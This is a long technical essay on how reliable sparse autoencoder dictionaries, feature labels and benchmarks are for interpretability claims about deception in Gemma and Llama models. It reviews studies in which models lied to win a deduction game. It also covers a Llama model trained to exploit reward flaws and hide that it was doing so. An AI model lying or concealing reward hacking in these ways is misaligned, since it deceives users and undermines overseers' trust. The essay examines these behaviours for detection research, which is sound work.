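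Configuration data can still be misleading. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists the dataset as the Pile, a public text collection, but Lieberum and colleagues trained the dictionary on text like that used for Google's first Gemma models. The entry probably refers to the text that Neuronpedia used to find example passages. The software also lets users ignore the stated conditions; one example in the SAELens documentation encodes random numbers.

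### How reliable the metrics are

Better descriptions would help less if the scores were unreliable. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) introduced what became the standard tests for dictionaries, with eight metrics and more than 200 dictionaries to compare. Chanin, one of its authors, later audited six of the evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and advised researchers to stop using two of them.

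One of the two, Targeted Probe Perturbation, deletes the features most relevant to one category, such as a profession, and measures whether a probe for that category loses more accuracy than probes for the others. Chanin scored the same Gemma Scope dictionary five times, changing only the random seed. At one common setting, the average score was 0.094, and two dictionaries scored once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be meaningful. At another setting, scores fell as training went on, which would mean that training made the dictionary worse.

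The other, Spurious Correlation Removal, measures how well deleting features corrects a deliberately biased probe. Chanin tested it on artificial activations built from known features, for which a perfect dictionary can be constructed. The metric ranked that dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

The rest of the suite did better, but it often did not clearly distinguish similar dictionaries. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 metrics showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded chance. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each seed. The most reliable of the audited evaluations was a version of sparse probing, which tests whether a few features can identify a concept. This version uses 113 datasets, while the original used five.

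These results come mostly from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, and from artificial data, so the rankings may differ on other models or data. Even so, a small advantage on a single run is a weak reason to choose one dictionary over another for safety work.

Mean squared error was the steadiest measure, but even a steady score can come from texts too short to reveal failures later in a context. For example, the published sparse-probing results for one Gemma 2 2B dictionary list a context length of 128 tokens, so a dictionary that failed from the 129th token onward would score just as well on that test.

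## Feature labels for Gemma Scope on Neuronpedia

Even a dictionary with good scores is only a list of numbered directions. In the invented claim about Gemma 3 4B, the researcher picked three features because their labels mentioned deception, so wrong labels would have invalidated the conclusion even if the weights were perfect. Researchers who use Gemma Scope often take their labels from Neuronpedia, where language models write most of them.

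### How a language model labels a feature

The standard labeling procedure comes from 2023 work on single neurons by Steven Bills and others at OpenAI. A language model describes each feature from the passages that activate it most. For the 16,384 features in one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Neuronpedia drew these from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens in total.

The last step is a test. A language model receives the description and some new text, without the real activations, and predicts how strongly the feature will respond to each token. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe a version in which the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths:

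$$\text{score}_i = \operatorname{corr}_t\big(\hat{f}_i(t),\, f_i(t)\big)$$

Here $f_i(t)$ is the strength of feature $i$ at token $t$, and $\hat{f}_i(t)$ is the strength predicted from the label. A score near 1 means the label is a good predictor of the feature's strength, and a score near 0 means the label doesn't help.

Some published labels have no score. For example, Neuronpedia lists three labels for feature 12494 in the layer-20 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, all marked "No Scores." One is about historical figures or events, another about code and databases, and the third is "roles and treatment contexts." Either at least two of them are wrong or the feature responds to several unrelated things.

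A high score isn't conclusive either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and found that the resulting labels could still score well. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) raises the separate problem that one accurate label can fit many features. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for news stories about fraud and another for characters who lie in novels. "Deception" would be a fair label for both, so citing only the label wouldn't identify which feature was used.

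### How often the labels are wrong

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked 200 of Neuronpedia's labels by hand because they wanted to use the labels as training data. They drew the features at random from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary of 262,000 features for layer 31 of the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of the features, the top passages had no clear pattern in common, so no short label could have been right. Of the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate for 22.

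That is a bad result, but it comes from one layer of one very large dictionary, and a sample of 200 has a margin of error of four or five percentage points. Good labels were also more common among low-numbered features, probably because Gemma Scope 2's training method prioritizes the features at the start of the list.

Some labeling failures are obvious. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* page describes the site's newer labeling prompt and shows a selection of recent labels. One label, for a Gemma 3 27B feature, is many paragraphs of a language model's unfinished reasoning about what the label should be, and another is the single letter "M."

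Meng and colleagues then filtered the labels with a language model, which compared each label with the feature's top passages. A label passed if it fit at least seven-eighths of the passages and scored at least 4 out of 5 for specificity, and if the passages scored at least 4 out of 5 for consistency. The researchers looked at 50 of the surviving pairs and found that the labels generally matched. Anyone can run the same filter on Neuronpedia's exported data without loading the model under study or the dictionary.

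An accurate label can still mislead if the feature often fails to activate on texts that fit the label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how often this happens in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated the feature and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

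Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Of those, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less, meaning they failed to activate on at least four out of five suitable texts. Unsuitable texts don't seem to be the cause. Human judges, who did not know which texts were which, rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

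Sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. For a researcher looking for a deception feature, a larger dictionary may well be more likely to have one, but that feature could also be more likely to miss cases.

These figures look much better than those of Meng and colleagues, mainly because Tian and colleagues were more selective about which features they tested. They began with 10,000 features and dropped 79% of them for having too few examples in 2 million tokens of text or for not reliably activating on shortened versions of their own examples. This filtering would have excluded a deception feature that activates only a few times per million tokens. When they added automatic labels to the instructions for GPT-4.1 mini, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature. They believe some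 labels were too general and imprecise.

### The November 2025 refresh

Neuronpedia refreshed many of its Gemma Scope labels in November 2025. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, the newsletter that announced the change, lists the dictionaries involved, all for the residual stream:

| Model | Features per dictionary | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 16k and 65k | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 |
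| Gemma 2 9B, base | 16k and 131k | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 16k and 131k | 9, 20, 31 |
| Gemma 2 27B, base (new to the site) | 131k | 10, 22, 34 |

The 26 dictionaries in the first three rows hold about 1.6 million features in total. Features in layers outside the list kept whatever labels they had. For example, feature 1858 in the layer-12 dictionary for Gemma 2 2B still has only its old label on Neuronpedia, though layer 12 is a common choice for research on that model.

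GPT-4o mini generated the old labels using a prompt that Neuronpedia adapted from OpenAI's 2023 method. The newer prompt gives the language model fewer instructions and relies more on its intelligence. It also adds more evidence, the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most.

"Refresh" suggests that the new labels replaced the old ones, but the old labels are still on the feature pages, above newer ones from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These are the labels for five features, the first two from the 9B chat model and the others from the 2B model, all at layer 20:

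| Feature | GPT-4o mini (old) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11552 | statements and phrases related to dishonesty and falsehoods | Statements about truth and falsehood | truth, lies, and accuracy |
| 12748 | instances of deception and misinformation | Dishonesty, deception, or misrepresentation | lying, falsehoods, misrepresentation |
| 4096 | nothing, as it did not activate for any content | Code, parentheses, or special characters | code and technical jargon |
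| 468 | terms related to scientific and technical processes | followed by a closing parenthesis | words followed by punctuation |
| 12494 | specific references to historical figures or events | Code, database, or technical terms | roles and treatment contexts |

The benefit is clearest for feature 4096, whose old label was useless. The new evidence also seems to help with feature 11946 at layer 16 of the 2B model. Its old label was about importing and exporting data, while the latest is "exporting files and formats." The ten tokens it promotes most are all forms of "export," "format" or "output," and none is a form of "import." The labels for feature 468 changed from a topic to punctuation, so if the new ones are right, anyone who used the feature to study scientific text was studying brackets instead.

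Changes to labels cause problems for people who cite or search for features by label. A researcher might search the 9B chat dictionary for every feature whose label contains "deception" or "dishonesty." With the old labels, that search returns both 11552 and 12748. With the Gemini 2.0 Flash labels it returns only 12748, and with the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labels it returns neither. The dictionary file and its checksum are the same in all three cases. Searching by meaning instead of exact words would help with 12748, whose three labels on Neuronpedia have nearly the same meaning.

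It would help less with feature 11552. Its old Neuronpedia label describes a dishonesty detector, while the newest describes a feature that also responds to talk of truth and accuracy. A model that writes "I want to be accurate here" might activate it, which would look like evidence of deception under the old label but would be unremarkable under the newest. Researchers can decide between the labels by running the feature on honest texts about accuracy, and they don't need a label to do that.

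Neuronpedia shows the prompt name and language model behind each label, but no date. A reader can't tell from a feature's page which of the Gemini labels Neuronpedia added in November 2025, or which labels were there when a given paper came out. Neuronpedia links to a specific saved version of the code for the newer prompt, but its *oai_token-act-pair* page identifies the older prompt only as the default on the code's main branch, which can change.

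Users can also add their own labels at any time. For feature 2304 at layer 34 of the 27B model, Neuronpedia shows both an automatic label about width and height dimensions and a label that a user generated with OpenAI's o4-mini. The second label describes the feature as responding to any standalone number.

All of this data is public. According to its *API and Exports* page, Neuronpedia offers complete downloads of some dictionaries and will provide others on request, usually within 48 hours. The page mentions no archive of earlier versions, so researchers who rely on the labels should save their own copy and state which set they used. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), for example, uses Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope as its baseline. Anyone repeating that comparison on a refreshed layer would need to know which of the three labels to use.

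### When labels slip by one row

Features can also end up with the wrong labels without anyone editing the label text. Labels and weights are usually stored in separate files, connected only by the feature index. If the labels shift down one row, every feature gets its neighbor's description, and none of the usual scores for a dictionary change.

The scores can't detect this because the order of the features has no effect on the reconstruction. Let $D$ be the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, and let $\Pi$ be any reordering of the features. Then

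$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + D\,f(x) = b_{\text{dec}} + (D\,\Pi^{\top})(\Pi\, f(x))$$

because $\Pi^{\top}\Pi$ is the identity matrix. The reordered dictionary adds up the same directions at the same strengths, only in a different order. Its squared error, its L0 and the model's loss are all identical, and a label table made for the old order is now wrong throughout.

A toy dictionary with four features shows how this could reverse a safety conclusion. The model has two activations per token, and the dictionary's decoder bias is zero. At one token the activations are $x = (0.9,\ 2.6)$. The dictionary numbers its features from 0, but somebody saves the label table with a program that numbers from 1.

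| Feature index | Direction | Strength | Correct label | Label after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 0 | cooking | none |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 3 | deception | cooking |
| 2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | sport | deception |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1 | French | sport |

The reconstruction is $3 \times (0, 1) + 1 \times (0.8, -0.6) = (0.8,\ 2.4)$. Before and after the shift, the squared error is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$ and two features are active. With the correct labels, the researcher reports that a deception feature is strongly active. After the shift, the feature labeled "deception" has a strength of zero, and the researcher reports no sign of deception.

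The strongest feature is now labeled "cooking", which could reveal the error if the text has nothing to do with food. But a researcher who looks only at the deception features won't see that label, and one missing label at the top of a table of 16,384 would be easy to miss. Cancer researchers at Duke University published gene lists with the same kind of one-row error.

A checksum would catch the shift only if someone had recorded the checksum of the correct table. Scoring the labels again would catch it, because a neighbor's label predicts a feature's activations no better than chance. Running a feature's top passages from the activation database through the model and checking that the feature with that number responds would also catch it. The filter that Meng and colleagues used would catch a shift between labels and passages, but it would miss a shift that moved both together, because it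 doesn't use the weights.

Gemma Scope 2 is a partial exception because its training also optimizes the first part of the feature list to reconstruct the activations without the rest. Testing that part separately would reveal a thorough shuffle of the dictionary, but probably not a shift of one row.

### An index error in SAELens issue 549

The same gap between two files can make people see a mismatch that isn't there. In *Canonical SAEs missing matching explanations (Gemma-2-2B)*, on SAELens' GitHub page, SleepyLan reported that a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 10 had only 2,304 features, while Neuronpedia's label file for it had about 16,384 rows. Many feature numbers were out of range, and SleepyLan asked for a label file with 2,304 rows or a way to crop the larger one.

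The files almost certainly matched. SleepyLan had read the second dimension of the decoder matrix, which in SAELens is the number of activations per token, instead of the first, which is the number of features. Gemma 2 2B's configuration file on Hugging Face gives a width of 2,304, and the dictionary's name includes "width_16k." The word "canonical" in the release's name probably added to the confusion. It marks the default choice for a given layer and size, but SleepyLan took it to mean a reduced set of features.

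Luckily, SleepyLan got error messages and stopped to ask about them. Cropping the label file to 2,304 rows would have stopped the errors but discarded 86% of the labels. A search for deception features would then have covered only the remaining 14%, with no warning that most of the dictionary was missing.

### Why retraining breaks references

Labels and indexes also don't carry over when someone retrains the dictionary with a different random seed. A concept that was feature 11552 in one run could be feature 300 in the next, or have no single feature at all.

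The share of features that reappear in another training run depends heavily on the settings and on what counts as the same feature. Paulo and Belrose's figure for Llama 3 8B was about 30%. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as present in another run if that run had a feature pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Dictionaries of the JumpReLU type, which Gemma Scope uses, did somewhat better, with about 60% and 4% respectively. More training helped only up to a point, and after 10 billion tokens about 8% of the features in the main setup still almost never reappeared.

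Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same similarity threshold with three seeds on Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. About 64% of the features appeared in all three runs when the dictionary used 64 features per token, and 56% when it used 128. At 256 the figure fell to 3%, partly because most of the features in those dictionaries hardly ever activated. Results for image models also vary widely. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), 50, 211 and 368 of 640 sampled features (8%, 33% and 58%) carried over to all four other seeds in three settings.

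Changing the amount of training data has a similar effect. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one common type of dictionary, 2% of the features closely matched a reference feature after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction at 50 million tokens was close to the reference's level, so someone who judged that dictionary by its reconstruction score might assume it had the same features as the reference.

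A shared feature number is weak evidence that two features are the same. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, feature 2782 in the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens had feature 2782 in the reference as its closest counterpart, but the two pointed in very different directions. One was labeled as being about the word "average" in statistical expressions, and the other as being about mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

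Groups of features reproduce better than single ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappeared still occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Each run may represent that region with a different set of directions, so the individual features change even though together they cover the same space. The researchers tested this explanation on artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional plane. Features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, while those inside it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but not that it accounts for all of them in real models.

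For a safety claim, it may therefore be better to measure a group of related features than to rely on one. Unstable features mostly respond to surface details of the text, and in Gerasimov and colleagues' study, GPT-5 could tell them from stable ones with 88% accuracy using only their labels. This is encouraging for a concept like deception, but a pattern across thousands of features is weak evidence that any particular one is stable.

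Someone who has downloaded a single dictionary usually can't train several more to find out which features are stable. Lim and colleagues instead estimate stability from six statistics of a single training run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranks the stable one higher about 87% of the time. The best single predictor is how closely a feature's nearest neighbors in the dictionary point in the same direction. They developed the method on a different type of dictionary from Gemma Scope's, so it would need testing on Gemma Scope before being used there.

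Anyone who cites a feature can also publish its direction, which for Gemma 2 2B is just 2,304 numbers. If the dictionary is retrained, other researchers could then search the new one for the closest match and report how close it is, which they couldn't do with only an index or a label.

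## Deception features in Llama 3.3 70B

In 2025 two research groups steered Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with features whose labels mentioned deception. One group tested whether this would stop the model from lying, and the other tested whether it would change how often the model claimed to be conscious. Both used a dictionary made by Goodfire and identified its features by label, not by number. Goodfire has since retired the service that displayed those labels. The dictionary is still available, but readers can't tell from the papers alone which of its features the researchers used.

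### From a hosted service to a rehosted file

On December 23, 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, a hosted service for reading and steering two Llama models. Users could search for a feature by its label and turn it up or down without running the model themselves. This was very helpful with a 70-billion-parameter model, whose weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision.

Goodfire then released the dictionary's weights on January 10, 2025, with *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The 70B dictionary is for layer 50 and has an L0 of 121. Goodfire trained it on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. The labels were available only through Ember. In March 2025 the weights repository, *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, contained the dictionary, a small configuration file and a readme, but no label table.

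Goodfire had also renamed the weights file. The original name contained "model.layers.50", which in Hugging Face's software identifies block 50, counting from 0. The new name has only "l50", which doesn't show whether the count starts at 0 or 1. The old name is still in the repository's history.

Goodfire reports in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that it removed about 3.5% of the features in its dictionary for that model and about 30% of those in its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures include dead features, which never activate. Most of the harmful features removed involved graphic descriptions of criminal content, but McGrath, in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, also lists "malicious behaviors" among the removed categories, which could include some kinds of deception. Safety researchers could ask Goodfire for access to the removed features.

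The size of the file offers a clue to how Goodfire removed them. A dictionary with 65,536 features for activations of 8,192 numbers has two large tables, one for encoding and one for decoding. At four bytes per number, they take up

$$2 \times 65{,}536 \times 8{,}192 \times 4 \approx 4.29 \text{ billion bytes}$$

The listed size is 4.3 GB. Deleting 3.5% of the rows would have reduced it to about 4.1 GB, so Goodfire probably blanked the removed features and left their rows in place. That would help users because the remaining features would keep their original numbers.

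In November 2025 Neuronpedia began hosting the same dictionary, and on November 22 it added steering. Its labels come from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, not Goodfire, and are based on 10,000 LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts of 128 tokens each. Some are poor or missing. Feature 45033 is labeled "Burberry, Gebiss, ebikes, arbres," and feature 978 has no label. Feature 33610 is labeled "will not lie," but the tokens it promotes most are forms of "say" and "admit." It may well be a feature for reporting what somebody said, so a researcher who searched for "lie" and steered with it could easily misread the result.

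Neuronpedia's *Goodfire · Llama 3.3 70B Instruct SAE* page lists the name of the weights file it uses, but not a commit. Its "Configuration" section shows "No Configuration Found," so a user has to look elsewhere for details such as input scaling and how the start token is treated.

In a note dated February 2026 on its page about the 70B dictionary, Goodfire announced that the API and demo interface "have been deprecated." Hugging Face still listed the repository containing the weights in June 2026, last updated on January 11, 2025.

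### Deception features in a game of lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether deception features respond when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side and wins by being elected president. Each model played the secret leader and received a made-up transcript of the first five rounds and the start of the sixth. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them.

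All 38 models lied at least once. The number of games per model ranged from 2 to 30, so this shows little about how often each model lies. Grok 3, for example, lied in two of its ten games, and a model that lies in 20% of games has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten. DeLeeuw and colleagues also prompted the models to play "ruthlessly to win," and they acknowledge that the results therefore can't show that models deceive spontaneously. They lost some of the records, including every trial for at least two open models, when Hugging Face closed its chatbot service, HuggingChat.

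For a Gemma 2 model, the researchers searched Gemma Scope for features by keyword. Four stayed inactive in most of the deceptive examples. Their labels were about deception and betrayal (feature 14971), deception and manipulation (6442), false claims by politicians (1741), and misinformation in the news (10248). Only feature 5665, for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

They then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's dashboard. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes:

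$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. Suppression here is stronger than switching the feature off, which has no effect if the feature is already inactive. Subtracting a deception feature's direction changes the activations even if the feature is inactive during a lie.

The group steered more than 100 features related to deception, identity, scheming and similar topics, in a version of the game that used snails and slugs to avoid political language. The model kept claiming to be a snail when it was the leader of the slugs, even when the feature "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was steered to −1 or +1, the ends of the range they used. Turning down a feature about bananas did keep the model from mentioning bananas. This control showed that the steering worked for at least some features.

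The main result had exceptions. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's writing. Amplifying a feature for articles and linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions. Another feature, labeled as being about people falling for tricks, could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. The researchers do not report how many times they ran each setting, so these effects are hard to tell from chance.

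### Which dictionaries the group used

Several names in the paper are wrong. DeLeeuw and colleagues call Goodfire's dictionary "LlamaScope," but Llama Scope is a separate set of dictionaries from another group, OpenMOSS, for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone who tried to use Llama Scope with the 70B model would get an error because the activations are a different size. The mistake would be harder to notice in another part of the paper, which uses Goodfire's layer 19 dictionary for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Llama Scope also has a layer 19 dictionary with the same input size, so it would load and run, but its feature numbers would refer to unrelated features.

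The paper also mentions a "Gemma 2 8B," but Gemma 2 comes only in sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. An appendix identifies the dictionary as "GemmaScope-res-16k" but gives no layer. Gemma Scope has residual-stream dictionaries of that size for all 26 layers of the 2B model, all 42 layers of the 9B model and three layers of the 9B chat model. Feature 14971 could therefore be any of 71 features, even if the researchers used only the default dictionary for each layer.

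According to the same appendix, the group took its feature numbers from the 16k dictionaries for its first run and used "the IT version" (the one for the chat model) in its later tests. It isn't clear whether the group looked up new numbers for the chat dictionary. If not, the later tests measured four arbitrary features, which would probably have been inactive whether or not the model was lying.

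### Why the deception features stayed inactive

Wrong labels are one possible explanation. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) tested Goodfire's labels for the 70B dictionary. A language model wrote texts to match a feature's label, and the researchers checked whether those texts activated the feature. About 50% did, compared with 70% for labels from the researchers' own method.

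An accurate label can also mislead. Because labels come from the passages that activate a feature, they tend to describe what a text is about. A feature labeled "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories in which people betray each other but not to a model falsely writing "I am a Liberal," since that sentence isn't about deception. This would also explain why steering worked for a topic like bananas but failed for lying, which is something the model does.

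Alternatively, the dictionary may have no feature for this kind of lie. Goodfire trained it on ordinary chatbot conversations, which probably contain few examples of a model lying to win something. Goodfire may also have removed a relevant feature, or the model may represent the lie through many features that each contribute a little. To test this, researchers could train two probes to tell honest games from dishonest ones, one using the full activations and the other using only the dictionary's features. If only the first probe succeeded, the dictionary would be missing the relevant information. The paper doesn't include this comparison.

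The conditions of use could also have been wrong. This is a serious concern for the Gemma test, because the layer is unknown and the feature numbers may have been mixed up. A simple check would be to run stories about betrayal through the same setup. If feature 14971 activated on the stories but not during the game, the setup would be fine and the label would more likely be the problem. For the steering experiment, the banana result makes a broken setup less likely, though DeLeeuw and colleagues note that Goodfire may have been running a compressed version of the model.

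Results also depend on steering strength. In its own demonstration, Goodfire steered Llama 3.3 70B to talk like a pirate while describing the Andromeda Galaxy. The style changed fully at a strength of about 0.5. At 0.6 most of the facts were still correct, but at 1 many were wrong. A test at −1 and +1 could therefore miss an effect that appears only at moderate strengths, before the answers deteriorate.

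Compression certainly affected a separate experiment on insider trading. The group gave a 4-bit version of a Llama 70B model 149 prompts about a stockbroker with inside information and sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade. They compared average feature activations when the model traded and when it refused. The 4-bit file they cite is for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, while Goodfire made the dictionary for the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. If the citation is right, the model differed from the intended one in version, training and precision.

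DeLeeuw and colleagues found that the activations separated the two kinds of response. They consider this a sign that unlabeled features can be useful where labeled ones failed. But the most distinctive features in the 8B model included "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns," which could reflect that one group of responses involved a trade. With 65,000 features and 149 prompts, some large differences between the groups would also appear by chance. The researchers did not test the features on new prompts.

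Bad labels seem to be the most likely reason steering failed in Llama. For Gemma, the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell whether the cause was bad labels or a bad setup.

### Steering claims of consciousness

A month later, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, reported large effects from the same dictionary. In their first experiment, they prompted GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own focusing and keep feeding their output back into their input, then asked about any direct subjective experience. The models described one in 66% to 100% of trials. Under three control prompts, Claude 4 Opus still often described one, but the other models almost never did.

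For the steering experiment, the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the self-focus prompt and then asked whether it was conscious. They wanted to find out whether its claims were a kind of role-play. If so, they reasoned, amplifying features for deception and role-play should produce more of them. They steered six features one at a time, at 13 strengths from −0.6 to +0.6, with ten runs at each. Berg and colleagues also published the underlying rates:

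| Goodfire's label | Claimed consciousness at −0.6 | at +0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Characters pretending or feigning behavior | 90% | 30% |
| Maintaining deception or cover stories through careful actions | 90% | 0% |
| The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona | 100% | 10% |
| Tactical deception and misdirection methods | 70% | 10% |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 60% | 10% |
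| Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature | 100% | 0% |

Without steering, the rate was 30%. Berg and colleagues also steered two to four of the features together, with 50 trials in each direction. The model claimed to be conscious in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified. The researchers suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies being conscious, but they do not claim that it is conscious.

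The combined result is far too large to be chance. The individual curves are less certain. Each rate comes from ten runs, so the unsteered rate of 30% is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 60%. The paper gives the same test statistic ($z = 8.06$) for the individual curves and the combined test, but that value matches only the combined test, which compared 48 of 50 trials with 8 of 50. The effect was weakest for the two features whose labels are most clearly about deception and strongest for the two about an assistant playing a role.

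The controls rule out some explanations. Under the control prompts, the model never claimed experience, whether the features were suppressed or amplified, so suppressing them does not simply make the model say yes to this question. Berg and colleagues also considered whether suppression might weaken the model's safety training, which teaches models to deny being conscious. They steered the same features on prompts about violence, sex, self-harm and other sensitive subjects. Suppression did not make the responses more harmful, but steering did have some effect. On a scale from 1 to 5, average toxicity was 1.00 with the features suppressed and 2.05 with them amplified.

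Berg and colleagues also tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified, and it did better under suppression in 28 of 29 categories. They take this as evidence that the features are related to honesty in general. But they don't compare either score with the unsteered model's, so readers can't tell whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so. Goodfire's pirate example suggests that amplification alone could make the model much less accurate, since amplifying even a feature that had nothing to do with honesty made it get facts wrong.

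The main missing control is a comparison with unrelated features. Suppressing the six features at −0.6 raised the rate from 30% to an average of 85%. If subtracting random directions of the same size had the same effect, the features' labels would be irrelevant. The labels could also be wrong in a way that changes the conclusion. For instance, the feature labeled as concealing an artificial nature might respond to any talk of being an AI. Suppressing it would then remove the usual "I am an AI" disclaimer, and the experiment would provide little evidence about honesty.

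Both groups steered a feature labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods." They probably used the same feature, but neither paper gives a feature number, and two features can share a label. If it was the same feature, the results still don't conflict, because steering along one direction can change what a model writes about consciousness without stopping it from lying in a game.

### Finding features without labels

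An independent researcher has since used the downloaded dictionary without relying on labels. The researcher studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and to hide that it was doing so. Those researchers had also released 3,573 pairs of responses, each with one response that conceals this goal and one that confesses to it.

The researcher ran every response through the model, averaged the activations at layer 50 over its tokens and encoded the average with Goodfire's dictionary. The researcher then tested whether each of the 65,536 features differed between responses that concealed the goal and responses that confessed it. At the usual 5% level, chance alone would produce about 3,300 positive results, so the researcher divided 0.05 by the number of features and required a p-value below about $7.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Of the features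 that met this threshold, 43 were more active when the response concealed the goal.

The results include feature numbers, so anyone can look up the same features in the file. They also include a comparison with the original Llama model, which had no training in concealment. In that model, the difference for feature 33404 disappeared and the difference for feature 53054 shrank by half. Judging by its strongest examples, feature 53054 responds to appreciative remarks that deflect a question, such as praise for the question. Such remarks could be a common way of hiding something in these texts without being a general sign of concealment.

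The published code and results also allow a reader to find problems:

- One of the five features listed as passing the threshold, 4028, has a p-value of about $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which doesn't pass.
- The description mentions a paired test, but the code runs an unpaired one.
- Averaging before encoding can hide a feature that is active only briefly. Suppose a feature has a bias of −1.0 and its encoder weights give 4.0 on one token and zero on the other nine. The feature has a strength of 3.0 on that token. But the average over the ten tokens is 0.4, which is less than the bias takes away, so the feature appears inactive.
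- The response pairs appear to be the same ones that taught the model to conceal its goal. Some of the 43 features might therefore respond to text the model learned to prefer, whether or not it conceals anything.

The effect disappeared when the researcher analyzed the full conversation instead of just the response. The researcher concluded that the signal is confined to the response, which may be right. However, the code for the main analysis cuts off each text after 512 tokens. If the full-conversation test used the same limit, it would have left out some responses entirely.

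This study claims less than the other two but is the easiest to check. It found features that differ between two sets of prewritten texts, and it did not test whether those features affect the model's behavior.

### What can still be rerun

The weights of every dictionary involved are public, so whether someone can repeat a result depends mostly on the other details.

| Result | Available | Missing |
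|---|---|---|
| Inactive Gemma Scope features | game prompt, dictionaries, five feature numbers | model size, layer, L0 |
| Steering Llama against lying | game prompt, dictionary | feature numbers, strength scale, number of runs |
| Insider-trading comparison | dictionaries, some feature numbers | the 149 prompts, exact model |
| Steering claims of consciousness | prompts, scoring instructions, dictionary | feature numbers, strength scale |
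| Features for concealment | model, responses, dictionary, code | exact versions of the files |

Only the concealment study can be rerun more or less as it stands. The Gemma result may be recoverable, because the paper gives five numbers with their labels. Neuronpedia still shows its older Gemma Scope labels, so someone could look up the five numbers in each of the 71 dictionaries. All five labels should match only in the right dictionary.

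The feature numbers are the first thing to recover for the steering experiments. Neuronpedia's new labels won't reliably lead to the same features. But Pepper and colleagues had Goodfire's original labels for 61,521 of the 70B dictionary's features, and de Lucena and Rosenblatt worked on both that paper and the consciousness study, so the two of them can probably still match the six labels to their feature numbers. Those six numbers would fit on one line, while DeLeeuw and colleagues would need to publish a list of more than 100.

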